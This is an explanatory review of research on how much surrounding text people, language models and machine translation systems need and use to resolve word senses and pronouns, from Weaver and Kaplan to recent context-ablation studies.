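# How Much Context Language Models Use for Word-Sense Disambiguation and Machine Translation

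## What does it mean to say that a model uses context?

Context is the text around a word or sentence that helps a reader understand it. Many words have several meanings, and a pronoun such as "it" means little without the text around it. Language models, which are programs that assign probabilities to text and generate it, also depend on context, as do machine translation systems, which must select a meaning before choosing a word in the other language. Researchers measure how much surrounding text these systems need and how much of it affects their output. These two amounts often differ, and neither equals the amount of text a system can accept.

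### Two examples

WordNet, a large electronic dictionary, lists moving fast on foot and directing a business among the senses of the English verb "run". In "She runs a successful company with over twenty employees", the words "company" and "employees" are enough to show that only the business sense fits. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (2025) uses this sentence in an experiment on how far context shifts a language model's judgement of a word's sense. Before the model received any sentence, it put 93% of its probability on moving fast.

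*A Large-Scale Test Set for the Evaluation of Context-Aware Pronoun Translation* (Müller, Rios and colleagues, 2018) uses the subtitle "It could get tangled in your hair" to show what goes wrong in translation into German. A German pronoun has to match the grammatical gender of its noun: *er* for masculine, *sie* for feminine, *es* for neuter. The previous sentence mentions a bat, and the German word for bat (*Fledermaus*) is feminine, so the translation must begin with *Sie*. Nothing in the subtitle itself favours *Sie*, and *Er* or *Es* would be just as grammatical.

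The other words in the sentence containing "runs" are its sentence-internal context. The mention of the bat is cross-sentence context, meaning text from other sentences of the same document.

Choosing the right meaning of "runs" is an instance of word-sense disambiguation (WSD), the task of deciding which listed meaning of a word a passage intends. The list is called the sense inventory, and for English it usually comes from WordNet. The task's difficulty depends a good deal on the list. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) includes an item about an old stone church standing amid the fields, for which WordNet offers 17 candidate senses of "field". A reader can immediately rule out the battlefield sense. Enclosed farmland and open plain are harder to separate, and the lexicographers who reviewed the item changed the official answer from plain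 to farmland. If the inventory merged those two senses, a reader would need less context to choose the right one.

### Available, needed and used

The amount of context can mean three things. Available context is the text the model receives. Needed context is the least text from which someone could determine the right answer. Used context is the part of the available context that changes the model's output. Any of these amounts can be large while another is small.

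Putting a whole novel before the sentence about the company increases the available context to hundreds of thousands of words, but the needed context is still a word or two.

A model may also need more context than it receives. One test item in Philippov and colleagues is the sentence "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth", where "study" could mean either the investigation or the document that describes it. The next sentence mentions "the report", which shows that "study" means the document. Even a very capable system could only guess this from the first sentence alone.

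A more awkward case for people who build these systems is when a model has the text it needs for the right answer but ignores it. *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Fernandes, Yin and colleagues, 2021) gives a passage that calls the Church merciful and continues, "It always welcomes the misguided lamb." The German word for church, *Kirche*, is feminine, so "It" should become *Sie*. The paper's ordinary context-aware model had the preceding sentence but still began with *Es*, as did a model without that sentence. The paper notes that such models "allow" the use of context but "do not ensure" it.

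A translation system can also fail to use context that is close to the ambiguous word. *Understanding and Enhancing the Use of Context for Machine Translation* (Fadaee, 2020) repeats an example from Annette Rios and colleagues in which a German sentence compares hedge-fund *Anlagen* with traditional *Anlagen*. The word can mean investments or industrial plants. Although the sentence contained all the context needed to choose the right meaning, the system translated the word as "assets" the first time and as "plants" a few words later, so hedge fund assets came out as no riskier than traditional plants.

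A model can also respond to text it does not need. It computes its predictions from all the available text, so even an unrelated paragraph before a sentence will usually shift the probabilities of the words that follow. Fernandes and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Yunsu Kim and colleagues that most of the improvement from added context came from effects nobody could interpret, such as noise that made training more robust. By the definition above, the model used that context, though not in the sense most people have in mind.

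A model may also use the wrong context. *Do Context-Aware Translation Models Pay the Right Attention?* (Yin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a speaker asks whether they have got "her report" and is told that "it" is in the infirmary. The French for report, *rapport*, is masculine, so "it" should be *il*, but the context-aware model wrote *elle*. A model that relied on *la*, a feminine pronoun in the same passage that refers to the patient, would make this mistake. We cannot tell from the output alone whether this model did so.

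A correct answer doesn't prove that a model used context either. Müller and colleagues found that English "it" was aligned with German *es* 33% of the time in their training data, with *sie* 8% and with *er* 6%. A system that uses only the current sentence will therefore tend to write *es*, which is right whenever the noun that "it" refers to is neuter in German.

### Tokens, probabilities and surprisal

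To measure whether context changes a model's output, researchers need a number for that output, and they can use the probability the model assigns to it. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an English word averages about 1.33 tokens. The model computes a probability for every possible next token from the tokens before it, and the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A translation system works the same way, except that its probabilities also depend on the source sentence. It can therefore score someone else's translation as easily as its own.

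The surprisal of a word *w* after a context *c* is the negative logarithm of its probability:

surprisal(*w* | *c*) = −log₂ *p*(*w* | *c*)

A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The probability of a sentence is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, so its surprisal is the sum of its tokens' surprisals.

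Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system gives *Sie* a probability of 0.1 when it has only the sentence about the tangled hair, and 0.8 when it also has the sentence about the bat. The earlier sentence reduces the surprisal of the right word by 3 bits, from 3.3 to 0.3. Averaging such reductions over many reference translations gives conditional cross-mutual information (CXMI). Fernandes and colleagues introduced this measure partly because they found "no clear definition" of context usage in the field.

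A model can also use context to different degrees. If the probability had risen only from 0.1 to 0.3, with *Es* still ahead at 0.5, the model would have counted as using the context, but its translation would still have been wrong. Researchers who compare probabilities and those who compare finished translations can therefore disagree about whether the same model used the context.

### Which side of the word the context is on

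Most current chat models are left-to-right, meaning that the probability of a token depends only on the tokens before it. Bidirectional models, such as Google's BERT (2018), compute an internal representation of each word from the text on both sides. Many translation systems combine the two designs, with one part reading the whole source sentence in both directions and another writing the translation from left to right.

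This matters for "She runs a successful company" because the deciding word comes after the ambiguous one. When a left-to-right model processes "runs", the only context it has is "She", so its internal state at that point cannot reflect the company. If the experimenter instead presents the whole sentence and then asks which sense is meant, the model computes its answer from all of it. The available context for the same sentence therefore depends on where in the text the researcher takes the measurement. The item about the study is a harder case because the deciding word comes a full sentence later.

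Translation systems are usually divided into sentence-level systems, which translate each sentence in isolation, and document-level systems, which also receive neighbouring sentences. Those neighbours can come from the source side (the original text) or the target side (the translation so far). The target side has an advantage for pronouns because it shows the gender of the noun the translator chose. English "a bat" does not mark gender, but German *eine Fledermaus* does, and a different German noun might have required a different pronoun.

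Words other than pronouns can also depend on other sentences. The same group's *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) searched translations of TED talks from English into 14 languages for words that became much more probable once the model had the preceding sentences. Besides pronouns, it found the choice between familiar and polite forms (French *tu* and *vous*), verb forms that English does not distinguish, consistent wording for the same thing throughout a document, and omitted words. The context a translation needs depends on the pair of languages as well as the English sentence. "I don't", after a sentence about people who know the future, has to become "I don't know" in Turkish, but Turkish has one pronoun for "he", "she" and "it", so the bat example would not be a problem there.

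### Counting context

Researchers count context in words, tokens or sentences. Work on translation mostly counts sentences, and the common phrase "a context of five" means the five sentences before the current one, on the source side, the target side or both. Müller and colleagues record how many sentences back each pronoun's noun lies, with 0 for the same sentence. The distance is 0 for 2,400 of their 12,000 test pronouns, so a pronoun does not always need context from other sentences. Philippov and colleagues include only the sentence itself in their minimal prompt, and add the five sentences before it and the one after it in their fuller prompt.

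Sentences are an imprecise unit of context because their length varies. The four subtitle lines before the reply about the report total 13 words, while the single sentence about the church and its fields has 34. A result measured in sentences of film dialogue may not apply to newspaper text, and converting it into tokens requires knowing the text it came from.

### The advertised window

Every language model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. Context windows have become very large. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) page lists one million. Belcak and colleagues give the length of *War and Peace* in English as about 753,000 tokens, so either model could process the whole novel at once.

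That figure is only an upper limit on the available context. Standing instructions and the earlier conversation take up part of the window, as *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026) points out for researchers who work through chat interfaces. Even text that fits may not have its intended effect. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model on tracking a variable through six steps in contexts of up to about 28,000 tokens. The two larger models stayed correct throughout, but the smallest had become less accurate by the time the context reached 16,000 tokens.

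The size of a model's context window is an even poorer measure of how much context is needed. Belcak and colleagues ran frontier models on long programming and document tasks while software repeatedly condensed the accumulated text, and accuracy barely fell. But their "short" contexts are commonly 16,000 to 50,000 tokens, far longer than a question about what "runs" or "it" means.

### Examples in a prompt are something else

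A prompt, which is all the text someone places in the window, often includes a few worked examples, such as English sentences with their German translations, before the sentence to translate. This is called few-shot prompting or in-context learning, and the word "context" in the second name causes confusion. The examples show the model the task, the target language and the style, but they carry no information about what an ambiguous word such as "bat" means in the new sentence. Linguistic context, which matters for word senses and pronouns, is text from the same document that bears on what the current words mean.

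In practice, context gets mixed up with examples, because the simplest way to give a chat model the previous sentences is to present them, with their translations, as examples. *Beyond the Sentence*, a survey by Appicharla, Gain and colleagues (2025), describes two attempts to separate their effects. Suzanna Sia and Kevin Duh compared five random example pairs with the five preceding sentences of the document, and the preceding sentences gave better translations. Random sentences from the same document also worked better than random sentences from elsewhere, and shuffling the order made no difference, which suggests that the improvement came partly from shared topic and vocabulary. Rachel Bawden and François Yvon gave their models a single example, either random or the previous line of dialogue. The previous line gave slightly better results, but the difference was too small to show whether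 it helped as context or only as an example.

A gain from adding earlier sentences is therefore weak evidence by itself that a model uses context. Testing this requires a random-context control, a run in which unrelated text replaces the true context. In *On Measuring Context Utilization in Document-Level MT Systems* (2024), Wafaa Mohammed and Vlad Niculae say a model uses the correct context only if its performance differs between the two runs.

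### Accuracy, F1, BLEU and COMET

Such comparisons measure performance with one of a few scores, including accuracy and F1. Accuracy is the share of items that a system gets right. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of given answers that are right) and recall (the share of all items that get a right answer). When a system answers every item, the usual pooled version of F1 equals accuracy. On the test set of Philippov and colleagues, a rule that ignores context and always picks a word's most frequent sense scores 61.6%, so accuracy in WSD should be judged against that baseline rather than zero.

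BLEU measures how many words and short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. COMET is a neural network that predicts how human judges would rate the translation, and generally agrees with them better than BLEU does. Both average over all the words of a text, few of which depend on other sentences. The reference for the bat sentence, *Sie könnte sich in deinem Haar verfangen*, has seven words, and a system that opens with the wrong pronoun, *Es*, can still match the other six.

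## How much context do people need to settle a word's meaning or a translation?

Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, raised this question before any working translation program existed. In *Translation* (1949), a memorandum on whether computers could translate, he asked readers to imagine seeing a book through an opaque mask with a hole one word wide. They couldn't tell whether "fast" meant rapid or motionless, but they could if the hole also showed enough words on either side. Weaver thought this had to be true because someone who has read a whole book knows what its middle word means, provided the book makes sense. He wanted to know the smallest number of words on either side that gives the right meaning in "a tolerable fraction of cases".

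He expected N to vary with the subject and the type of word. It might be zero for an article known to be on a mathematical subject and higher for one on sociology. It would be zero for words such as "the", and only occasionally large for nouns, verbs and adjectives. He also wondered whether the nearest nouns would be more useful than the nearest words of any kind.

### Kaplan's experiment

Abraham Kaplan, a philosopher at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested Weaver's question on people in a 1950 report for the RAND Corporation, reprinted in a journal as *An Experimental Study of Ambiguity and Context* (1955). He took 140 nouns, verbs and adjectives from random sentences in ten scientific and mathematical books. Each word had at least three dictionary senses, and the average was 5.6. For each word, Kaplan listed ten senses, adding false ones to the real ones to reach ten. The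 list for "appear" included the real senses "seem, look" and "attend before a tribunal" and the false sense "shine faintly".

Seven people then marked every sense that seemed possible. Kaplan called them translators, but they worked only in English. Each person judged each word alone, then in only one of seven settings, which ranged from a single neighbouring word to the whole sentence. For each word, Kaplan divided the number of senses a person marked in context by the number that person had marked for the word alone. A lower percentage means that the context ruled out more senses.

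| Context shown | All seven readers | Three least accurate | Three most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word before | 75% | 109% | 59% |
| One word after | 57% | 67% | 51% |
| One word on each side | 47% | 58% | 46% |
| Two words before | 50% | 57% | 48% |
| Two words after | 56% | 63% | 52% |
| Two words on each side | 44% | 60% | 36% |
| Whole sentence | 47% | 76% | 26% |

Two words on each side did as well, on average, as the whole sentence, and later researchers mostly cite Kaplan for this result. But the readers who had best recognised the senses of the isolated words ruled out more senses with the whole sentence than with two words on each side, while the least accurate readers ruled out fewer.

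When the context consisted only of function words such as "the", "of" and "which", 61% of the senses remained, against 46% when it included at least one content word. Kaplan recommended one word of context on each side, or two if one of the neighbours was a function word. He estimated that a short context cuts an average of five and a half senses to one and a half or two when the readers are accurate and the neighbouring words are informative.

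Readers still did not always settle on one sense, and when they did, it was not necessarily the right one. Kaplan had no answer key for the words in context, so he could count only how many senses people kept. A reader who picked a single wrong sense would have made the context look very effective.

Later studies of other languages gave similar numbers. Ide and Véronis (1998), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Word Sense Disambiguation*, list several on Russian and French that agreed with Kaplan, including Choueka and Lusignan's *Disambiguation by short contexts* (1985), which found two words of context highly reliable for French and a single word reliable in eight cases out of ten. Liu, Hua and colleagues (2014), in *Manual Investigation on Context for Word Sense Disambiguation*, worked out by hand how much context each word needed and found averages between 1.5 and 2.5 words on each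 side, with nouns needing the most. A few cases that need more context hardly change such averages. One is the sentence about the microbe study in the previous section, which needs a word from the next sentence.

### Programs that needed more than people

By the early 1990s, researchers were training programs on large collections of text, and these programs benefited from much wider contexts. In *Using Bilingual Materials to Develop Word Sense Disambiguation Methods*, Gale, Church and Yarowsky (1992) used the debates of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. They picked six English nouns whose French translation reveals the sense. "Duty", for example, becomes *droit* when it means a tax and *devoir* when it means an obligation. From 60 examples of each sense, their program learned which words tended to occur nearby. It then classified new examples by adding up the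 evidence from every word in a window, ignoring word order.

The program was right 86% of the time with six words of context on each side and 90% of the time with 50. Beyond that, accuracy levelled off. The program still did better than chance when the nearby words were hidden and it was given only ten words from 10,000 words away.

This does not mean that anyone needs 10,000 words of context. A debate about tariffs stays on that topic, so distant words mostly repeat information from nearer ones. Gale and colleagues knew that people manage with less, but argued that a machine should use any context that helps. They compared the case to computer chess, where copying human strategy is not always best. Their program had no grammar, word order or general knowledge, so it probably needed more words than a reader would.

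### Local and topical cues

A reader can work out a word's meaning from two kinds of cues. Local cues are nearby words, often in a particular grammatical relation to the ambiguous word, such as the object of a verb. Topical cues are words from anywhere in the passage that reveal its subject. "Base" has many senses, but Ide and Véronis point out that a text containing "pitcher" and "ball" probably uses the baseball one.

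Local cues are very reliable when they are present. *One Sense Per Collocation* (Yarowsky, 1993) tested them on 380 million words of text, using pairs of words or senses that a reader or listener might confuse. For example, "aid" and "aide" sound alike, but "foreign" came before "aid" 718 times and before "aide" once, while "presidential" came before "aide" 63 times and never before "aid". When a noun had an informative word directly to its left, that word alone indicated the right choice 99% of the time. But this rule gave an answer for only a third of the nouns, because the others either had no such word or had one that had not appeared in the training data. Combining all the local cues tested gave an answer in nearly every case, and 92% of those answers were right.

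Topical cues are weaker but rarely absent, and their value depends on the part of speech. Yarowsky found that distant words alone still allowed fairly accurate decisions for nouns, but that accuracy fell steeply with distance for verbs and adjectives. Most of the information about a verb's sense came from its object, and most of the information about an adjective's sense came from the noun it modified. A context length chosen for nouns may therefore be longer than verbs need.

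The other occurrences of the same word are also a topical cue. In *One Sense Per Discourse* (1992), Gale, Church and Yarowsky showed pairs of encyclopedia lines containing the same ambiguous word to five judges, including themselves. Of the 54 pairs taken from a single article, the majority judged that 51 (94%) used the word in the same sense. The paper's better-known figure of 98% also counts words with only one sense, which are assumed to make up 60% of all words. In the Brown Corpus, a more varied collection of American English, 102 of 106 pairs matched. If this holds, a reader who is unsure about "sentence" in the first paragraph of an article can often settle it from a mention of a judge in the tenth.

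### Window sizes before neural networks

No single window size was best for the systems of this period, because local and topical cues both carry information. Ide and Véronis report Yarowsky's later estimate that three or four words are enough for ambiguities that depend on local cues, while those that depend on the topic need 20 to 50. Three words on each side became a common default for systems that used only local cues.

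De Oliveira, Hausmann and Zhekova (2011), in *Is Three the Optimal Context Window for Memory-Based Word Sense Disambiguation?*, tested this default on 57 English words from a public competition. Their program labelled each new example by finding the most similar examples in its training data. They expected a wider window to help, but the best average score, 60.6%, came from using one word on each side, compared with 58.4% for three words and 58.5% for five. They suggested that the extra words added more noise than useful information.

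Their program had access to more than one word on each side. In every run it also received the nearest noun, verb and preposition before and after the target, however far away they were. In the researchers' example, which ends "decided to wash all his clothes", the program received "clothes", five words after "decided", even with the window set to zero. The best window also differed between words. For "watch" the score was highest with one word on each side, while for "provide" it rose from 85% with one word to 96% with three. The experiment therefore measured how many extra words this kind of program could handle with limited training data, not how many a reader needs.

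### How finely the dictionary divides senses

All these numbers depend on the sense inventory. Gale and colleagues chose nouns with two very distinct senses. Kaplan left out technical senses and any he could not clearly tell apart. Dictionaries such as WordNet, which benchmarks still use in 2026, make much finer distinctions.

Martinez and Agirre (2000), in *One Sense per Collocation and Genre/Topic Variations*, repeated the test of local cues with WordNet senses for 21 nouns and verbs. The cues were right about 70% of the time, compared with up to 99% in Yarowsky's two-way choices. They also confirmed Krovetz's 1998 finding that the rule of one sense per discourse fails when the senses are as fine as WordNet's.

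More context does not always help people choose between such senses. Martinez and Agirre found that human annotators had given "important point" the sense of a precise location all three times they labelled it in the Brown Corpus, but the sense of an isolated fact both times in the *Wall Street Journal*. They attributed the difference to error or differing criteria. The phrase is easy to understand, and another paragraph would not have told the annotators which definition the dictionary's editors had in mind.

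### Context for a translation

Translators do not always have to settle a word's sense. Gale and colleagues observed that English "interest" and French *intérêt* are ambiguous in much the same ways, so a translator can often keep the ambiguity. In other cases a translator needs to know more than an English reader does. Japanese has five verbs for wearing clothes, depending on the part of the body, although few English speakers would say that "wear" has five senses. Translating a word can therefore take less or more context than picking its dictionary sense.

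In *On Context Span Needed for Machine Translation Evaluation*, Castilho, Popović and Way (2020) surveyed people to find out how much text someone must see to translate a sentence or judge a translation of it. The survey used 300 sentences from reviews, subtitles and literature, and covered 18 target languages. About a third of the sentences needed context beyond the sentence itself, and 23% of that third (about 8% of all the sentences) needed more than two preceding sentences. The most common difficulties were ambiguous words, terminology and grammatical gender.

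Most sentences in this sample needed no cross-sentence context, and one or two earlier sentences were often enough for the others. But Castilho and colleagues found that some difficulties and distances to the needed context depended strongly on the text type and target language. The average distance also varies with the kind of difficulty. A fixed rule such as "show the judge two previous sentences" will therefore give more context than necessary for some texts and too little for others.

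Surveys also have a weakness that Kaplan's method did not, because they record what people think they need, and people can miss an ambiguity without the context that reveals it. A translator who sees the sentence about the microbe study on its own might not notice its second meaning and so report that it is clear. Surveys could therefore underestimate the share of sentences that need context. Yin and colleagues instead asked translators to mark the particular words they relied on.

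### What a human baseline can settle

If people can reliably choose the right sense of a word from the two words on each side, those words contain enough information for a reader with ordinary knowledge, so at most that much context is needed. Researchers can then test a model fairly on the same words, because its failures cannot be due to a lack of text.

Human failure is harder to interpret because it may not come from a lack of context. Given a whole sentence, Kaplan's least accurate readers kept 76% of the possible senses, while his most accurate readers kept 26%. The less accurate readers probably struggled with the vocabulary rather than the amount of text. A researcher who tested only them would have concluded that a sentence is too little context.

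Like language models, people can be influenced by context they do not need. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, showed that judges may score a sentence's translation differently when the translations of neighbouring sentences are made worse.

A human baseline cannot show which context a model used, because a model can be right without using the context, as with German *es*. To find out, a researcher has to change the words the model receives and see whether its answer changes.

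## What can be learned by shortening or scrambling the context?

Researchers alter a model's context in two ways. In context ablation, they remove part of the context and measure how the model's output or score changes. In context perturbation, they shuffle or replace words without changing the length. The score can be accuracy on word senses or BLEU on translations. Most of these methods come from next-word prediction, where every word of a text is a test item.

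### Effective context length

The basic experiment measures a model's surprisal at a fixed set of target tokens from real text, giving it only the last *k* tokens before each target. The average surprisal over all targets is the loss, L(*k*). The researcher repeats this with longer and longer contexts, up to the full text, and picks a tolerance. The effective context length is the smallest *k* for which L(*k*) − L(full) is below that tolerance. The targets must stay the same throughout, because other words might be easier or harder to predict whatever the context.

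Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has these losses in nats:

| Context | Loss | Gap to the full text |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 4.10 | 0.75 |
| 50 tokens | 3.60 | 0.25 |
| 200 tokens | 3.42 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 tokens | 3.36 | 0.01 |
| Full text | 3.35 | 0 |

For the same model and text, the effective context length is 200 tokens with a tolerance of 0.1 nats, but 1,000 tokens with a tolerance of 1% of the full-text loss, or 0.0335 nats. The result also depends on which lengths are tested, since a run at 120 tokens might have met the 0.1-nat tolerance too.

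Many papers report perplexity, the exponential of the loss in nats. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model just as uncertain, so a loss of 3.35 means a perplexity of 28.5. A 1% tolerance in perplexity allows a loss gap of only about 0.01 nats. By that standard, even 1,000 tokens of context would be borderline in the example.

Research on very long inputs uses almost the same term to mean the longest input that a model handles reliably. In *LongBench Pro* (2026), GLM-4.6, which has an advertised window of 198,000 tokens, produced unstable output on inputs of about 190,000 tokens. Like the advertised window, this length only limits how much context is available.

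### Averages and rare words

In the example, the loss with 200 tokens is 0.07 nats above the loss with the full text. This gap could arise if the full text made every target about 7% more probable, or if it left 99 targets in 100 unchanged and raised the probability of the hundredth from 0.0008 to 0.88. The hundredth might be the surname of a character last mentioned several chapters ago. With a tolerance of 0.1, the effective context length is 200 tokens in both cases, but in the second, a model limited to 200 tokens would give the surname a probability of only 0.0008.

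*Lost in the Middle* (2023), a study of how models handle long inputs, cites a theorem by Vatsal Sharan and colleagues showing that if the past of a text contains only limited information about what follows, ever longer contexts can improve predictions only marginally on average. Under that condition, even a perfect predictor would have a nearly flat loss curve at long distances, so a flat curve is weak evidence that a model ignores distant text.

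*A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) describes one response, LongPPL, a version of perplexity that averages over only the tokens that depend on distant context. Several studies had found that ordinary perplexity on long texts did not predict how well models understood long documents, but LongPPL scores did track performance on long-document tasks.

### Measurements since 1951

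Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, ran an early version of the experiment with people in 1951. They guessed the next character of a text from the characters before it, and Shannon thought the remaining uncertainty levelled off after about 100 characters.

In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) tested how much context an LSTM language model uses. An LSTM is a neural network that reads one token at a time and updates a memory of fixed size. They defined its effective context as the length at which perplexity came within 1–2% of its value with unlimited context. Perplexity was only 1% above that value with about 150 tokens of context for *Wall Street Journal* articles and 250 for Wikipedia. Changing the network's size or training settings changed its perplexity but not the shape of the curve of perplexity against context length.

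The averages combined words that needed very different amounts of context. Context more than 50 tokens back made no difference for words that appeared at least 800 times in the training text, while rarer words needed more than 200 tokens. Determiners such as "the" needed only about ten. Weaver had also expected words like "the" to need the least context, though he meant the context needed to determine their meaning.

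By 2021 most language models were transformers, which can access earlier tokens directly instead of compressing them into one memory. *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (Sun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) studied the Routing Transformer, which accepted up to 8,192 tokens, and measured its perplexity on 220,000 tokens from books published before 1919. Overall, perplexity stopped improving beyond about 2,000 tokens of context.

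Some groups of tokens continued to benefit from longer context. About a tenth of the targets had last appeared more than 2,000 tokens earlier, and predictions of these kept improving as the context grew to 8,000 tokens. The model could also follow simple patterns over long distances. When the researchers changed the heading "Chapter IV" in one novel to "Chapter V", 2,300 tokens before the real "Chapter V", the loss on the "V" in the real heading rose by more than 10. Continuous fiction benefited from up to about 5,000 tokens of context, more than magazines and textbooks did.

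These studies tried a limited set of context lengths. Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, tested every length from 1 to 1,023 tokens. This was practical because a single run of the model over a stretch of text gives a prediction after each token, each with a different context length. Sliding the stretch along the document one token at a time produces every combination of target token and context length.

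One study tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-2 and a larger open model, GPT-J, on eight English documents. Most of the improvement from longer context came between 8 and 256 tokens, and for most parts of speech GPT-J's loss leveled off at 16 to 64 tokens. The exception was proper nouns, which were the hardest words to predict with short contexts but improved steadily and became easier than common nouns at 162 tokens.

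Cífka and Liutkus also pointed out a weakness of the loss, which depends only on the probability of the word that actually came next. They compared the model's whole list of probabilities with and without the shorter context, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(*c*) = Σ *p*ₘₐₓ(*w*) log [*p*ₘₐₓ(*w*) / *p*_c(*w*)]

Here *p*ₘₐₓ(*w*) is the probability of word *w* with the longest context, *p*_c(*w*) is its probability with only *c* tokens, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The result is zero when the two lists are identical. It matches the definition of used context more closely than the loss does, because it measures any change in the model's predictions, including changes that don't improve accuracy.

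More recent work measures how much context a model needs to predict each token. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the shortest context with which a model ranked the correct next token first, with a probability at least 0.2 higher than the runner-up's. They tested three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on texts of up to 7,000 tokens, including news, book chapters and government reports. For 75–80% of the tokens tested, the last 96 tokens or fewer were enough.

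This figure overstates how local language is, because the researchers included only tokens that the model predicted correctly and confidently, which left out many of the hardest words. Even when the model still guesses correctly from a short context, the probabilities it gives to other tokens may have changed. When the researchers required all the probabilities to stay close to those from the full text, the model needed longer contexts. With a strict threshold, some tokens needed nearly all of the text, mostly in the shorter documents.

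In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured how the average loss of four modern models changed with context length. On web text, the loss was still falling slowly at around 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 tokens, with no sign of a plateau. On poems, it seemed to level off. The effective context length for web text could be a few hundred tokens or longer than the experiment could measure, depending on how much extra loss one tolerates. The researchers could not tell whether the difference between genres came from the texts themselves or from the models' training data.

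The finding that most tokens need little context is consistent with average loss that keeps falling as context grows, because a small share of tokens can account for the later gains. Since 2018, researchers have largely moved from reporting one context length per model to reporting a curve of loss against context length, or a separate length for each token.

### Scrambling, deleting and replacing

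Shortening a context changes both the amount of text and the information in it. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) separated these effects using BABILong, a test that hides simple facts in filler. With about 32,000 tokens of filler, Anthropic's Opus model answered one type of question correctly 95–100% of the time. Cutting the text to a quarter of its length without regard to content lowered the score to 30%, because the cut often removed the necessary fact. When the same amount was cut but filler was removed first, the score was 95%.

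Researchers alter words in the context without changing its length to find out what kind of information the model takes from it. Khandelwal and colleagues shuffled parts of a 300-token context. Shuffling words within a 20-token stretch mattered only in the most recent 20 tokens, about one sentence. Shuffling all the words more than 50 tokens back had almost no effect.

That result alone could mean that the model ignored the distant words. The researchers therefore replaced those words with a random passage of equal length from the training text. The loss rose, so the model was using the identity of the distant words but not their order.

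This replacement run is a random-context control. Its value is easiest to see by extending the invented example. Suppose that the last 200 tokens stay intact and the researcher alters only the 800 before them:

| The 800 earlier tokens | Loss |
|---|---|
| Left as they were | 3.36 |
| Same words, shuffled | 3.38 |
| Removed | 3.42 |
| Replaced with unrelated text | 3.45 |

The true text lowers the loss by 0.06 nats compared with removing it, and by 0.09 nats compared with replacing it with unrelated text. The extra 0.03 nats is harm done by the unrelated text, so researchers should not count it as a benefit of the true text. Reporting both comparisons avoids this mistake.

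In one of Khandelwal and colleagues' tests, replacing words did more harm than deleting them. When a target word had already occurred within the previous 50 tokens, deleting the earlier occurrences raised perplexity by almost 9%, while replacing them with other words raised it by up to 14%.

Experiments that delete one class of word need a control that deletes as many words at random, because deleting any words does some damage. Khandelwal and colleagues removed all the content words more than five tokens before the target, and perplexity rose by about 65%. Removing the same number of words at random raised it by 17%, so content words mattered more than average. Removing the function words raised perplexity by about 15%, roughly the same as random deletion of as many words, so this increase doesn't show that function words matter more than average.

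Sun and colleagues shuffled up to 6,000 tokens at the start of the Routing Transformer's context, or replaced them with text from another book. Neither change noticeably affected overall perplexity as long as the last 2,000 tokens were intact, though shuffling lowered it slightly. But both changes hurt predictions of words that had last appeared more than 2,000 tokens back. The model seems to have used some information about which words had occurred far back, but little about what the passage meant.

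Shuffling words can also lower scores far less than replacing them. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) reports tests of whether models could extract the answer from a written chain of reasoning for problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Models scored between 62% and 90% when the words of the reasoning were shuffled, but between 0% and 2.7% when they were replaced with words drawn at random from the same frequency distribution. Finding an answer in existing reasoning may require little more than the right number in the text, so these scores don't show that word order is unimportant for understanding a sentence.

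A control can also reveal a flaw in the measurement. In *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, Barenholtz (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B sequences of random tokens. Perplexity fell as the context grew, even though distant tokens in a random sequence cannot help predict the next one. An experiment that only shortened the context could therefore find a long effective context length even for random tokens.

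Barenholtz measured how much each increase in context length lowered perplexity on 30-token target passages, then subtracted the reduction produced by the same words in scrambled order. The passages came from ten collections of speech and writing, including English fiction, Turkish talks and Finnish literature, and the contexts ranged from 0 to 1,024 tokens. On random sequences, almost no benefit remained after the subtraction. On real text, the remaining benefit per token fell roughly in proportion to 1/*d*, where *d* is the distance from the target.

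At that rate, tokens 100 to 1,000 back contribute about as much in total as tokens 10 to 100 back, because there are ten times as many of them and each contributes about a tenth as much. Measured in log-probability instead of perplexity, the benefit fell a little faster than 1/*d*, so nearby text contributes a larger share of the total.

Word order beyond 50 tokens had almost no effect on Khandelwal and colleagues' LSTM. Barenholtz found that scrambling a single distant stretch, while leaving everything nearer in place, still raised perplexity in the newer models, though the effect faded quickly with distance. The order of whole sentences mattered mainly within the last 100 tokens. Beyond that, most of the benefit came from intact sentences, in any order.

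### Models tested on lengths they never saw

A model may do badly on a shortened, lengthened or scrambled context simply because its training included no such input. Lupo, Dinarelli and Besacier (2022), in *Focused Concatenation for Context-Aware Neural Machine Translation*, showed how large this effect can be. They trained English–Russian systems on windows of consecutive sentences. Each system translates the whole window, keeps only the last sentence's translation, and then moves the window forward by one sentence.

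A system trained on windows of two sentences scored 32.73 BLEU. It lost 9.23 points when the researchers gave it windows of three sentences, and 12.14 points with four. But a system trained on windows of four sentences scored 32.45, so the extra sentences did little or no harm to a system that had learned to handle them. Plotting one system's score against window length can therefore make extra context look harmful when the system just wasn't trained on windows that long.

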